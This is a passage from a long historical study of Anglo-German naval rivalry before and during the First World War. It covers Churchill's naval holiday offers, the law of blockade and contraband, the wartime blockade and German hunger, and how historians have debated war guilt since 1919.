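Between the first and second offers, Tirpitz unexpectedly appeared to accept the British standard. According to the Auckland Star's *Limiting the Fleets*, he told the budget committee on 7 February 1913 that a ratio of 10 German ships to 16 British would be acceptable for the next few years. *Germany & Britain*, a New Zealand newspaper report, records that Churchill told the Commons he was satisfied. The Spectator later summarised his view that the two governments were in practical agreement about proportions through "an independent coincidence of opinion" rather than a bargain.

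Tirpitz and Churchill agreed on less than it seemed, because Tirpitz accepted the 16 to 10 ratio as a limit on British strength, while Churchill offered it as a minimum. Churchill did not count ships paid for by the colonies, and he expected to raise the ratio later. In March 1913 he forecast that by 1920 Britain would have 41 battleships of the newest and most powerful type, which newspapers called super-dreadnoughts, and Germany would have 24. The ships that Malaya and Canada had offered would bring the British total to 45, nearly twice the German number.

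Churchill saw that the coincidence would not last if Britain questioned it closely. He told the House of Commons that one could logically argue that Germany, having accepted the ratio, should begin no more ships until Britain did, but that pressing the point would lead only to a refusal and a quarrel.

### What a year's pause would have changed

If Britain had 32 capital ships and Germany had 20, the ratio would be exactly 16 to 10. These numbers are chosen for convenience, but they are close to the real ones. By Churchill's count in March 1913, Britain had 36 ships built or building and Germany had 23. The British total includes the two *Lord Nelson* battleships, which he treated as equal to dreadnoughts, and excludes the colonial ships.

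| | British ships | German ships | British ships per 10 German | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position, or after a year's pause | 32 | 20 | 16.0 | 12 |
| After building 5 and 3, as planned for 1913 | 37 | 23 | 16.1 | 14 |
| After building 4 and 2, as planned for 1914 | 36 | 22 | 16.4 | 14 |
| After building 25 and 14 over six years | 57 | 34 | 16.8 | 23 |

A year of building would leave the ratio between the two fleets almost unchanged. If anything, Germany would do slightly better by pausing, and it would save the money. The British Treasury saw a pause as an obvious saving, since both countries were spending millions of pounds with little effect on the ratio.

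To Tirpitz, the same table showed a German fleet that would always be too weak. After fifteen years of building ships, he did not want to remain at 20 against 32. In Lanchester's model, a British fleet of 32 that could all join the battle would destroy the 20 German ships and have 25 left. A pause would have fixed the balance at a point where the British could win with few losses, permanently so if one pause led to others. It would also have kept Britain's surplus of older battleships useful for longer, an advantage that a count of dreadnoughts does not show. Churchill had told the Commons in 1912 that every new German ship hastened the decline of these older ships.

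Building would not have improved the German position either, provided that Britain kept its promise to answer every ship. The underlying disagreement was over whether Britain would keep it. If Britain was certain to do so, Germany was wasting its money and lost nothing by stopping, but if there was a fair chance that British taxpayers or Liberal backbenchers would tire first, a holiday would have relieved them just as the strain began to show. In February 1912 Churchill wrote to Fisher that the German navy had depended on uncertainty about whether Britain would give up, and he published his building plans years ahead to end that uncertainty.

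By 1913 the evidence favoured Churchill. The Liberals had already paid for the eight ships of 1909 and for Britain's response to the German naval law of 1912, and the Conservatives wanted to spend more. A German government concerned only with the number of ships should have accepted the naval holiday and saved the money.

### Objections in Germany and in Britain

German officials' objections to a naval holiday went beyond the number of ships. The Navy Law fixed when work on each ship would begin, and Captain Henderson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported in November 1913 that going back on it was "practically a constitutional impossibility". Langhorne also quotes his warning that another offer would only help the supporters of a bigger fleet. Tirpitz had partly created the legal obstacle himself, and the Reichstag had amended the law three times when he wanted more ships. It could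 also have postponed two ships if the government had asked.

Tirpitz was less sure of the Reichstag's support than he sounded. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party there in January 1912. Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned that year over the cost of the fleet, and Tirpitz found his successor just as difficult. In the late spring of 1913, Tirpitz complained that heavy taxes and the widespread wish for an understanding with Britain were preparing the way for Churchill's plans. Maurer argues that this concern was one reason Tirpitz wanted the naval holiday offers to stop.

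A naval holiday would also have left German shipyards and armour makers idle for a year, and they would have dismissed their men. Churchill could reply that British yards would lose twice as many ships, but those yards were fully occupied. He told the Commons in March 1913 that a shortage of skilled labour was delaying their existing work.

The colonial ships gave the Germans their best argument. Malaya had paid for one battleship, and the Canadian government proposed to pay for three, all in addition to the British programme. Churchill reckoned that the empire would begin nine capital ships in 1913, against three German ones. He answered the objection by promising that an arrangement for 1914 would cover the whole empire. The Canadian Senate then defeated the bill for the three ships (International Churchill Society, 2015), and in June the *Daily News* suggested that Britain might build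 three more to replace them. Ships that Britain had described as an extra gift from Canada began to look like part of what the Admiralty needed, and Langhorne records that both the German Chancellor and the foreign secretary protested.

The German government cared most that the proposal offered no political return. Lichnowsky told British ministers that the two countries should first create a healthy atmosphere, after which they would see that the competition was absurd. Grey and Churchill thought the ships themselves spoiled the atmosphere. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure of naval arms control to such conflicting aims: British leaders wanted to remove a threat to their security, and the Germans wanted a powerful battle fleet. German officials also distrusted Churchill, who had made the offer. Goschen wrote that they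 could not get it out of their heads that Churchill had "something up his sleeve". In his diary he wrote, more simply, that they were irritated because they could not very well accept the offer and expected the British to remind them later that they had refused it.

Many people in Britain disliked the naval holiday too. Arthur Lee, who had alarmed the Germans in 1905 and now spoke for the Conservatives on the navy, saw "almost insuperable obstacles" to it. The Conservative member Bolton Eyres-Monsell called Churchill's position undignified and wanted Britain to show its resolve by raising a loan, according to Hansard (1913). The *National Review* called Churchill a mountebank. Crowe thought any negotiation with such an unscrupulous adversary "highly dangerous", and Goschen believed that steady building would impress the Germans more than another speech. King George V agreed with the Emperor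 that Churchill should drop the subject. Grey disagreed, and his support in July 1913 allowed Churchill to make the Manchester offer.

### Churchill's motives

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Maurer quotes, thought that probably only Churchill took the naval holiday seriously. Lord Esher doubted that even Churchill did, writing after the Manchester speech that he was too clever to have expected a favourable reply and had been "playing to the radical gallery". But Lichnowsky, who often talked to Churchill and had no reason to flatter him, reported to Berlin that Churchill meant the proposal seriously and considered it practicable.

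There is good evidence that Churchill wanted the offers to help him at home. He later wrote that in January 1912 he had expected his requests for money to be stronger if he could show that Britain had tried and failed to reach an agreement. In the winter of 1913–14 Lloyd George and many Liberals were pressing him to cut the naval estimates. In May 1914 he told Grey and Asquith that he did not expect the Germans to agree, and asked them to bear in mind the strong feeling about naval spending and the difficulties he faced.

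That last letter is also the best evidence that Churchill was sincere. The German government had invited a British squadron to the Kiel regatta in June, and Ballin and Cassel were trying to arrange for Churchill to go with it and meet Tirpitz. Churchill's private agenda began with the naval holiday, followed by a limit on the size of capital ships, a reduction in the "unwholesome concentration of fleets in Home Waters", and mutual inspection of shipyards to end spying. The last three items were technical and secret, and he could have won applause from Liberals without them. Thinning out the fleets would have reduced the danger of surprise attack, and the inspections went further than the visits by attachés that Tirpitz had refused in 1909. Grey objected to a visit by the First Lord at that moment and suggested that the naval attachés begin talks instead. Asquith supported Grey. Wilhelm and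 Tirpitz did not want to negotiate and did not pursue the matter.

Maurer concludes that Churchill was sincere and needed the offers for domestic reasons, which fits the documents better than either view alone. Britain would have saved £12 million if Germany had accepted, and a refusal would have made it easier for Churchill to ask Parliament for the money. He wrote to a newspaper editor in August 1912 that steady building would "break these fellows' hearts in peace, or their necks in war". He wanted to end the race on terms that left Britain the winner, and he probably saw no contradiction in that.

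Maurer is less persuasive when he writes that Churchill was trying to rescue German leaders from a trap of their own making. The battle fleet had made Germany less safe, but Churchill's offer would have left Germany with a weaker fleet, the same hostile neighbours and no promise about what Britain would do if it went to war with them.

### The détente and its explanations

Anglo-German relations improved nonetheless. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Grey chaired a conference of ambassadors in London, and Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that Grey deserved Europe's gratitude. After the naval talks failed, the British kept negotiating with Germany about the Baghdad railway and the future of the Portuguese colonies in Africa, and the two governments had nearly completed both agreements by the summer of 1914.

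One explanation is that Germany ran short of money for ships because the army had become more urgent, not because its leaders had changed their minds about the navy. Military spending by the great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and most of the increase went to armies. The Defence Bill that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg introduced in April 1913 was for the German army, which had to face a recovering Russia as well as France. In the spring of 1914 Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks, mainly to make the fleet readier for action, and Bethmann Hollweg held him off by citing the cost and the diplomatic damage.

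Others think that Tirpitz knew he had lost. His acceptance of a 16 to 10 ratio supports this view, and Maurer reports that by the spring of 1914 Tirpitz thought more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, though Wilhelm still wanted them. But Tirpitz's request for money in the same months shows that he was still committed to the fleet, even though he had given up on adding more ships for the time being.

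Tirpitz claimed in his memoirs that deterrence had worked. He argued that the risk of war with Britain fell each year as respect for the German navy grew, and that relations were closer in 1914 than in 1896, when Germany had no significant fleet. In March 1914, when a colleague observed that Germans were already being told to credit their fleet for the better relations, Crowe added that every German, "from the Emperor downward to the stable boy", believed it.

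Churchill and Lloyd George were willing to support German colonial ambitions in 1912 because they wanted a naval settlement, so Tirpitz's old hope that the fleet would bring political leverage had some basis. But Germany could use the fleet to gain colonies only if it was ready to give up some of the ships, and Tirpitz fought every proposal to do so. His claim that the fleet deterred Britain has two weaknesses. No evidence has appeared of a British plan to attack that the fleet could have prevented. And the German fleet was not gaining on the British one in these years, so its growing strength cannot explain why the British became friendlier.

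Churchill attributed the détente to the end of quarrels among the British themselves. The scares of 1904 and 1909 had been loud because politicians disagreed about whether the danger was real and how to meet it. Once they had agreed on a response, they could be polite to Germany. This explanation fits the timing better, since British alarm was greatest when the lead in dreadnoughts looked narrowest. It also means the détente rested on a British superiority that Germany had failed to prevent and had not accepted. The colonial agreements did not address the question on which the talks of 1912 had failed, and Haldane's warning that Germany could not count on British neutrality in an attack on France still stood.

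## Belligerent rights and the blockade of Germany, 1907–1919

Churchill's Glasgow speech of 1912 did not address the danger to German merchant shipping. The law of naval war limited what a navy could do to trade, at least on paper, and between 1907 and 1911 the British government had several chances to tighten those limits. Its offers and refusals help test the claim that British supremacy threatened no peaceful state, because a treaty binds a government more firmly than a speech does.

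### Capture, contraband and blockade

A country at war could seize merchant ships flying the enemy's flag, even though they belonged to private firms. The rule that armies should respect private property on land did not apply to navies at sea.

A navy at war could also stop neutral ships on the high seas and seize contraband, meaning goods useful in war and bound for the enemy. Lawyers distinguished absolute contraband, such as shells, from conditional contraband, such as food, which a navy could seize only if it was meant for the enemy's forces or government. Britain and the United States held that they could seize contraband bound for a neutral port if its final destination was the enemy.

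A blockade closed the enemy's ports to every ship and every cargo. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 required a blockade to be "effective", so the navy had to keep enough warships near the coast to prevent access (a close blockade). In a distant blockade, the warships waited hundreds of miles away at the exits from the North Sea. Seligmann, in *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?*, points out that this was not legally a blockade, and that ships so far from the coast could only capture German vessels and search neutral ones for contraband.

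### Private property at The Hague

At the Hague Conference of 1907, the American delegates proposed to exempt private property at sea from capture, except for contraband and ships that broke a blockade. Germany supported the proposal with reservations. Britain voted against it, as did France, Russia and Japan, and it failed.

The exemption would have covered more British ships than German ones. In a debate printed in Hansard (1911), the minister Lord Beauchamp put the British merchant fleet at 11 million of the world's 22 million tons. But the Royal Navy could protect British ships, while Germany had no comparable way to protect its own. *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), by the historian Alan Kramer in 1914-1918-Online, reports that Germany's 1,500 or so merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week in August 1914. The Allies captured 245, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports,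 and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

Under the American proposal, German merchant ships could have kept trading with any port that Britain was not legally blockading. Britain would have given up its quickest and cheapest way to attack German trade. Tirpitz would have lost part of his case for the battle fleet, because that case rested partly on the danger to German trade.

The British delegates were far more generous about contraband. They proposed to abolish it altogether, and when the other powers refused, they argued for narrow definitions. Britain expected to need the right to seize contraband less than any other belligerent right, and it feared that right most in other hands because a broad definition could endanger its own food supply. The navy's plans for war with Germany relied on blockade, and the Admiralty would not give way on it. Charles Ottley, the director of naval intelligence,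 wrote that he would "ruthlessly sink, capture or destroy" any vessel that tried to enter a blockaded port.

### The Declaration of London

The Hague Conference also agreed to create an International Prize Court, to which neutral owners could appeal when a country at war took their ships or goods. The court needed a code of law, so Britain invited the main naval powers to London. Ten took part, according to lagen.nu's *London Declaration on the Laws of Naval War, 1909* (1909).

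The result largely suited the Admiralty. The *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (ICRC, 1909) listed arms and military equipment as absolute contraband, and food, fuel and railway material as conditional contraband. Another list named goods that could never be contraband, including cotton, rubber, metallic ores, oil seeds and nitrates for fertiliser. Conditional contraband was safe from capture if the ship was due to unload it in a neutral port.

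The table shows how these rules applied to cargoes on neutral ships, assuming Britain had no legal blockade, and what Britain later did.

| Cargo | Shipped to Hamburg, under the Declaration | Shipped to Germany through Rotterdam, under the Declaration | British policy from March 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shells | Liable to seizure | Liable to seizure | Stop |
| Flour for the German army | Liable to seizure | Free | Stop |
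| Flour for German civilians | Free | Free | Stop |
| Cotton, rubber or nitrates | Free | Free | Stop |

A close blockade would have let Britain stop everything bound for Hamburg but only absolute contraband bound for Rotterdam, because under Article 18 blockading forces "must not bar access to neutral ports or coasts".

In 1909 the Declaration would have restricted Britain fairly little, since Britain still planned to blockade the German coast. The Admiralty abandoned that plan in May 1912. If the Declaration had then been in force and Britain had obeyed it, Britain could have captured German ships and seized munitions, but Germany could have imported most of what it needed in neutral ships. Seligmann finds that in July 1914 the Liberal government still intended to ratify the Declaration.

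### The House of Lords, 1911

The government had to change British law before the new court could hear appeals. Its Naval Prize Bill passed the Commons in December 1911 by 172 votes to 125, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Prize Bill* (1911), and went to the Lords a few days later.

Ministers defended the bill mainly as a way to protect British trade and food. Press Association's *Laws of Naval War* reported that the Foreign Office minister Thomas McKinnon Wood had warned in June that without the Declaration an enemy might treat food as absolute contraband, and Britain "would have to build more Dreadnoughts". According to The Spectator, McKenna, the First Lord, told the Commons that the navy could guarantee the food supply anyway. Beauchamp told the Lords that "our power at war remains undiminished", which would not have reassured Germans.

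Lord Selborne, a former First Lord, led the opposition. He objected that Britain, with half the world's merchant ships, would have no more votes on the fifteen-judge court than a small South American republic. He also feared a clause that let a navy seize food bound for a place "serving as a base" for the enemy's forces. He quoted two German generals who had written that railways made a whole country into a base. An enemy who took that view could treat every British port as a military one and sink neutral grain ships on their way there.

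Selborne preferred to rely on neutral protests. He argued that a court would let a country at war tell an angry neutral to wait for the judges, who would rule only after the war, when the damage was done. Without a court, the country would have to consider whether the neutral might become an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill by 145 votes to 53, according to The Spectator (1911). Selborne had been thinking of Britain's food supply, but his reasoning also described Britain's own position fairly well, because American protests restrained the British more than any legal text did for the first two and a half years of the war.

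### British plans for economic war

From about 1904 until 1912, British plans for war with Germany put destroyers close to the German coast, with cruisers behind them and the battle fleets further back. Their main task was to warn the battle fleets if the German fleet came out, but they could also make a commercial blockade legal. The Admiralty dropped the scheme because of German submarines, mines and coastal guns, and because rest, repairs and the long voyage would have kept two thirds of the destroyers away from their stations at any time.

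Naval officers disagreed about how much economic pressure could achieve. Ottley predicted that grass "would sooner or later grow in the streets of Hamburg". Sir Arthur Wilson, later First Sea Lord, thought a blockade of the German North Sea ports "would be almost useless" if the Netherlands stayed neutral, because goods would go through Dutch ports instead. In Seligmann's view, most of the naval leadership expected pressure on trade to bring the German fleet out to fight, and did not count on it to win the war. The Germans expected the British to attack near the German coast, so each navy was planning for a battle that required the other to come to it.

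Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) gives a much more dramatic account. Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014), in *Roundtable XV 18*, set out his argument and praise his research. Lambert argues that the Admiralty planned to use Britain's control of shipping, marine insurance, trade credit and telegraph cables against Germany, and expected the shock to wreck German finance and end the war quickly, without a large British army on the Continent. A committee under Lord Desart recommended the plan in 1912, and in December the Committee of Imperial Defence, with the prime minister and other senior ministers present, adopted the main recommendations. Ministers also authorised the Admiralty in advance to begin some measures as soon as war broke out. The measures began in August 1914, but within weeks bankers, shippers and neutral governments were protesting, and the Cabinet retreated.

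Kramer thinks there is little evidence for a plan of quick victory and that Lambert sustains his argument for one by ignoring most of the documents. He cites a long critique by the historian John Coogan that reaches the same conclusion. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann observes that Britain in fact carried out a slow economic strategy. He also notes that Treasury and Board of Trade officials told the 1912 inquiry that cutting off trade with Germany, Britain's best customer, might harm British finances as much as German industry.

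The decisions of 1912 show that ministers took economic war seriously and prepared for it. They are weaker evidence that ministers expected Germany to collapse quickly, and the speed of the retreat in 1914 suggests that they had not accepted the consequences of such a plan. On either reading, these preparations do not show that Britain meant to start a war.

If Lambert is right, though, British supremacy was more threatening than a count of battleships would suggest, because Britain could have attacked the banking and insurance that everyone's trade depended on. In the roundtable, the historian Harold James points out that the first victims of the policy were neutrals, above all the United States, where cotton piled up unsold and prices fell. British power could therefore seriously harm a country that had no quarrel with Britain.

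Avner Offer made food central to his account of the war in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989). He traced British interest in economic war to Germany's growing dependence on imports, and quoted a 1905 memorandum which accepted that pressure on trade "would take time to produce" results. He also argued that Germans ate less during the war and were sometimes hungry, but did not starve.

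### The two fleets at war

The British Grand Fleet went to Scotland, and the German High Seas Fleet stayed mostly in port. Kramer writes that German operational planning for a naval war with Britain began only on 30 July 1914. This cannot be literally true, since the German staffs had planned ten years earlier to seize Denmark as a defence against a British attack, but it suggests how little thought the navy had given to a war in which the British kept their distance.

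German cruisers overseas did no lasting damage. Admiral Maximilian von Spee's squadron beat a British force off Chile in November 1914, but British battlecruisers destroyed it near the Falkland Islands in December. By January 1915 Germany had sunk only about 2 percent of British merchant shipping. Closer to Britain, German ships shelled Scarborough and other coastal towns and escaped, because British patrols in the middle of the North Sea often missed raiders, as they had in the manoeuvres of 1912 and 1913.

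The main fleets fought once, off Jutland in Denmark, on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had 21, as well as six older battleships. The British lost three battlecruisers and more than 6,000 men. The Germans lost one battlecruiser, one of the older battleships and about 2,500 men before escaping to port. They had inflicted heavier losses on a stronger enemy, as Tirpitz had hoped, but 34 of the British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers at the battle survived, compared with 20 of the German ones. No third navy was waiting to take advantage, and the blockade continued as before.

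Germany turned to submarines, which had played only a small part in its plans. In February 1915 it declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans, Emperor Wilhelm II forbade attacks on passenger ships, and in September the navy suspended the campaign around Britain.

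Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. For four months the submarines sank an average of almost 630,000 tons a month, and the First Sea Lord, Sir John Jellicoe, warned the war cabinet of disaster. But the United States entered the war in April, and the British began to send merchant ships in convoys escorted by warships. Of 16,693 ships that sailed to or from Britain in convoy, 99.1 percent arrived. The submarines had come much closer to defeating Britain than the battle fleet did, which gave some support to the French writers of the *Jeune École*.

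In late October 1918, with defeat certain, the German naval command ordered the fleet out for a last battle, the kind of pointless gesture that Galster had feared in 1909. The crews refused to sail, and their mutiny grew into a revolution. After the armistice, most of the modern ships went under British guard to Scapa Flow in Scotland, where their crews sank them in June 1919.

### From contraband control to total blockade

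In August and October 1914 the British government adopted the rules of the Declaration of London "with certain modifications", according to an official statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*. At first it did not intend to starve German civilians. Cruisers patrolling between Scotland, Norway and Iceland sent suspect ships into harbour, and officials in London decided whether to release the cargo. The patrol grew from eight ships to about forty.

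Goods reached Germany through its neighbours. In the first year of the war, exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. On 11 March 1915, in response to the German submarine campaign, Britain banned all goods going to or from Germany. It then pressed Germany's neutral neighbours to import no more than they had before the war, so that they would have nothing left over to sell to Germany. Seligmann describes many of these measures as plainly unlawful. The government justified them as reprisals for German violations, a defence it could not have used if Germany had kept to the law.

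The American government protested in October 1915 that no rule was better settled than the one against blockading neutral ports, according to the text in *Nelson's history of the war*. But after entering the war, the United States imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands, and by 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany had stopped. Britain rationed the imports of the Dutch and Scandinavians, with whom it was at peace, despite Campbell-Bannerman's earlier assurance that British sea power had no designs on other countries' legitimate trade.

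The blockade proved Germans right about what Britain could do to their trade, but it is poor evidence of what Britain intended before 1914. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after Germany had invaded Belgium, and tightened the blockade in stages under pressures that nobody had fully foreseen. The threat of a blockade over the Transvaal in 1897 is a better guide to how a British government might have used this power in peacetime. That threat was a warning against interference in southern Africa, not a plan to destroy a commercial rival.

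### Hunger and its causes

Estimates of the German civilians who died of hunger-related diseases range from 478,500, by the historian Jay Winter, to 800,000, from German sources compiled just after the war. C. P. Vincent repeats the higher figure but admits that it may be too high. In December 1918 the Reich Health Office counted 762,796 deaths above the normal level and blamed all of them on the blockade. The blockade was still in force, and the Office was using its study to argue that it breached international law.

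The death toll alone does not show how many people the blockade killed. Kramer thinks Germany's own problems probably reduced its food supply more than anything the Allies did. The army took two thirds of male farm workers and many horses. By the end of the war, farmers were growing wheat and potatoes on nearly a third less land. The government set maximum prices, so farmers hid food or sold it illegally, and the cities went hungry while many villages did not. In the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, people in the cities ate swedes because they could not get potatoes.

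Kramer also argues that Germany lost imports mainly because it went to war with the countries that supplied them. This is convincing for Russian grain and for oil seeds from the British Empire, but less so for wheat. By his own figures, Germany imported about 2.5 million tons in 1913, two fifths of it from the United States, which was neutral until April 1917 and eager to sell. British pressure kept much of that trade from resuming. However, Germany grew most of its own bread grain, so even this loss cannot by itself explain the hunger.

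### The blockade after the armistice

The Allies kept up the blockade after the armistice of 11 November 1918 to prevent Germany from resuming the war. Working-class families in the cities went through months of near-famine. Kramer notes that the German army held 1.5 million tons of food, and that Allied troops entering the Rhineland found plenty of food in the countryside. In March 1919 the Allies allowed relief supplies through, partly because the German government warned of a communist rising. By the time Germany signed the peace treaty on 28 June, it had imported about 346,000 tons of grain, flour and fodder.

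The Allies kept up the blockade until July 1919, eight months after the armistice. During those months Germany was no longer fighting and had handed over its best warships, so Britain's argument that it was responding to an invasion had become much weaker.

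## How historians and political scientists have judged the rivalry since 1919

The peace treaty of June 1919 tied money and territory to the question of who had caused the war. Article 231 held Germany and its allies responsible for the war's damage, and the Allies used it to justify reparations. According to Stephen Lee's survey of the debate, an Allied commission had already concluded that the Central Powers planned the war in advance. The historian John Keiger explains that Germany could challenge both the article and the payments if it could show it was not solely to blame. Many early writers on the naval rivalry were therefore arguing a political case, and some worked for a government.

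### The war guilt dispute

Tirpitz published his memoirs in 1919, largely to answer Germans, including Bethmann Hollweg, who blamed the fleet for making an enemy of Britain. He replied that British hostility was older than the fleet. He cited Bismarck, who in 1898 had regretted that relations with England were not better and, according to Tirpitz, knew of no remedy except holding back German industry. Tirpitz wrote that Germany could have had British friendship only by becoming "a poor agricultural country" again. He also claimed that the British had never taken a naval agreement seriously, because they accepted a fixed ratio only in 1913.

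Britain did not start a war in 1904–05, though Tirpitz thought that such a war would have carried no risk for Britain. This counts against the view that commercial jealousy was the real cause, which would have given Germans reason to fear Britain whatever ships they built. Tirpitz's complaint about the ratio is also unfair, because the terms he drafted in autumn 1909 never reached London.

The German Foreign Ministry set up a War Guilt Section and commissioned a forty-volume edition of its own papers. Cornelissen and Weinrich, in *German Historiography on World War I, 1914–2019*, describe one of the editors, Friedrich Thimme, as a scholar who insisted on proper methods but also hoped to discredit the belief that Germany alone was guilty. The campaign reached far beyond scholars. A press report in the diaries of the Australian war historian Charles Bean describes an association with 1,100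 branches and links to 170 German newspapers abroad.

In 1928 Gooch and Temperley printed Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply in the British government's edition of documents. The Spectator's *The Entente and the War* (1928) called the memorandum a "cold, dispassionate indictment" of German policy and left historians to choose between Crowe and Sanderson. Thimme attacked the memorandum in 1929 in two articles in the *Berliner Monatshefte*, a journal devoted to the war guilt question. One title referred to Crowe's "famous swindle document". In 1931 Hermann Lutz published a book calling Crowe the "evil spirit" of the Foreign Office. Lutz was hardly a neutral critic, since he worked for the War Guilt Section from 1919 to 1937, according to MDWiki's *Hermann Lutz*.

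Lutz had been more careful in an earlier book on Grey, which The Spectator reviewed with some respect in *The German Case* (1928). He rejected the German legend of Grey as a ruthless schemer and blamed Russia most for the war, then Austria-Hungary. He faulted Grey for not realising how much the entente encouraged nationalists in France and Russia. Lutz also argued that Britain could have saved the peace in July 1914 by stating its position clearly and at once. If he was right, Berlin might have responded to a plain British warning, close to the one Crowe had recommended.

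The memorandum showed that German suspicions of the Foreign Office had been partly correct, but not that they were reasonable at the time, because people in Berlin in 1907 had not read it. Lutz probably also overrated Crowe's influence. *The Career of Sir Eyre Crowe* (Cosgrove, 1972) treats the idea that obscure officials could steer foreign policy by intrigue as one of the myths about the war's origins. Crowe's reputation in Britain rose when Germany went to war again. In November 1939 *The Spectator* wrote that his account of German ambitions deserved to be quoted "again and again".

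By about 1930, many historians in Britain and America shared what Cornelissen and Weinrich call a "comfortable consensus" that all the powers were to blame. That consensus lasted in Germany until 1961, when Fritz Fischer argued that the German government bore the main share of responsibility.

### Explanations from inside Germany

Eckart Kehr had already looked for the origins of the fleet in German society. In a 1930 book on battleship building and party politics, he argued that the Navy Laws rested on a bargain in which industrialists gained orders for ships, landowners gained higher tariffs on grain, and both gained an alliance against the Social Democrats. His evidence came from the parties, the press and the business lobbies of the 1890s. Few German historians welcomed the argument, but it spread abroad. *Cunning Passages*, a study of the use of history at the Nuremberg trials, finds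 that followers of Kehr who emigrated to the United States influenced the prosecutors' view of the German past.

Volker Berghahn used the navy's files to develop this approach in 1971. He argued that Tirpitz had a domestic aim as well as a foreign one. A fleet whose ships had to be replaced by law would escape the Reichstag's control, and success overseas would draw Germans away from socialism and towards the monarchy.

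On this account, German leaders needed an enemy more than they feared one, and British restraint would have made little difference to them. Tirpitz's memoirs offer some support for this view. He recalls that in the summer of 1907, before his office had decided on the *Novelle* of 1908, the parties were already competing to champion it.

The domestic explanation accounts for the Reichstag's votes better than for Tirpitz's choice of a fleet designed to fight in the North Sea. It also does not account for German fear, which the plan to seize Denmark and Bülow's private letter to Holstein show was not just an act. The fleet had also failed to unite the propertied classes by 1909, when the Conservatives refused to pay the taxes it required.

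### Kennedy and the wider antagonism

Paul Kennedy's 1980 study covered the half century before the war and compared the two countries' economies, parties, newspapers and pressure groups. He thought German industrial growth was the deepest cause of the rivalry, and that the battle fleet made it worse but did not create it. In his account, Britain wanted to preserve the existing distribution of power, while Germany wanted to change it for partly defensive and partly aggressive reasons.

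Other scholars have since added popular culture to the causes of the rivalry. Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) draws on the historian Jan Rüger to describe fleet reviews and ship launches as a "naval theatre" that fed hostility even after Britain had won the race. Longson traces the British image of a German menace to worries about the empire and politics at home, as well as to dreadnoughts.

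Kennedy's account makes German resentment easy to understand, since British power stood in the way of changes that many Germans wanted. But a country can obstruct another without meaning to attack it. The account also risks making the antagonism look inevitable, even though relations improved between 1912 and 1914 while the economic causes were still present.

### What drove the Admiralty

Tirpitz's defenders and critics had both assumed that the Royal Navy was responding to Germany. Sumida and Lambert questioned this after studying the Admiralty's finances, technology and strategy. *Between Empire and Continent* lists the pressures they identified. Warships had become very expensive just as the Boer War strained the budget. Torpedoes, submarines and the telegraph were changing how fleets could fight. The Admiralty was also watching the French and American navies. Fisher and others doubted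 Mahan's teaching about decisive battles between capital ships.

The revisionists' most distinctive claim, which Seligmann summarises but rejects, is that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia than about Germany, and that Fisher meant to give up battleships, guard the British Isles with torpedo craft and protect the oceans with battlecruisers. They reason that France and Russia had invested in armoured cruisers that could attack British trade on the oceans, while Germany had a battle fleet that Britain could shut up in the North Sea.

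If the redistribution of 1904 was not aimed at Germany, the Germans who took it as preparation for a "Copenhagen" misread it. But the danger was real, because a fleet strong enough to defeat anyone could defeat Germany.

Seligmann replies that the Naval Intelligence Department was assessing the German danger from the start of the century, and that British officers respected German crews and engineering far more than Russian ones. During centuries of war with France, Britain had built a chain of fortified harbours along the Channel coast. It had few on the North Sea coast, much of which lay nearer to German naval ports than to British ones. By August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnoughts, and it stationed them all against Germany.

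The last point is decisive only for 1914, not for 1904. The intelligence reports are better evidence for the early years, but they show that some officers were worried, not that the Admiralty built or moved ships for that reason. Bönker argues that France, Russia, the cost of ships and the defence of the empire shaped British naval policy until well after 1906, and that Germany became a primary concern only by 1908, after the new German amendments and the destruction of the Russian fleet. Selborne's minute of November 1904, in which he worried about France, Russia and Germany, fits this view well.

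By Bönker's dating, alarm in Germany peaked several years before British planners concentrated on Germany, which they did in large part because of German shipbuilding. Bönker also notes that historians of Germany tend to stress the German challenge, while historians of the Royal Navy tend to play it down, so the files scholars read may affect how important they judge that challenge to be.

### British choices

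Recent diplomatic historians have asked a similar question about the Foreign Office. Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, rejects the view that Germany acted and Britain merely reacted. He quotes Salisbury's 1901 warning that real sympathy between Russia and England would put the other powers "in a very inferior position". Only four years later, Grey made friendship with both France and Russia central to his policy. During the crisis over Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908–09, one contemporary thought Britain "more Russian than the Russians". Rose calls his characters "gamblers" in answer to Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), which spread responsibility for the war across several capitals.

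Rose also thinks earlier historians judged the British public too leniently. These historians treated German opinion as the product of manipulation and British opinion as a healthy influence, although the two countries' newspapers behaved in much the same way.

If Rose is right, German complaints of encirclement had more substance than the British admitted. Salisbury had foreseen how an agreement with Russia would affect Germany's position, so Grey could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. This makes the German fear of isolation reasonable, but it does little to justify the fear of a surprise attack. Rose quotes the historian Paul Schroeder's warning that proving Germany blundered does not prove that its blunders caused the outcome, and the same caution applies to British gambles.

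The argument matters politically in Germany. Cornelissen and Weinrich report that in 2014 many Germans read Clark's book as clearing the German Empire of guilt, and that the dispute over guilt crowded out every other aspect of the war's centenary.

### Two models of threats and concessions

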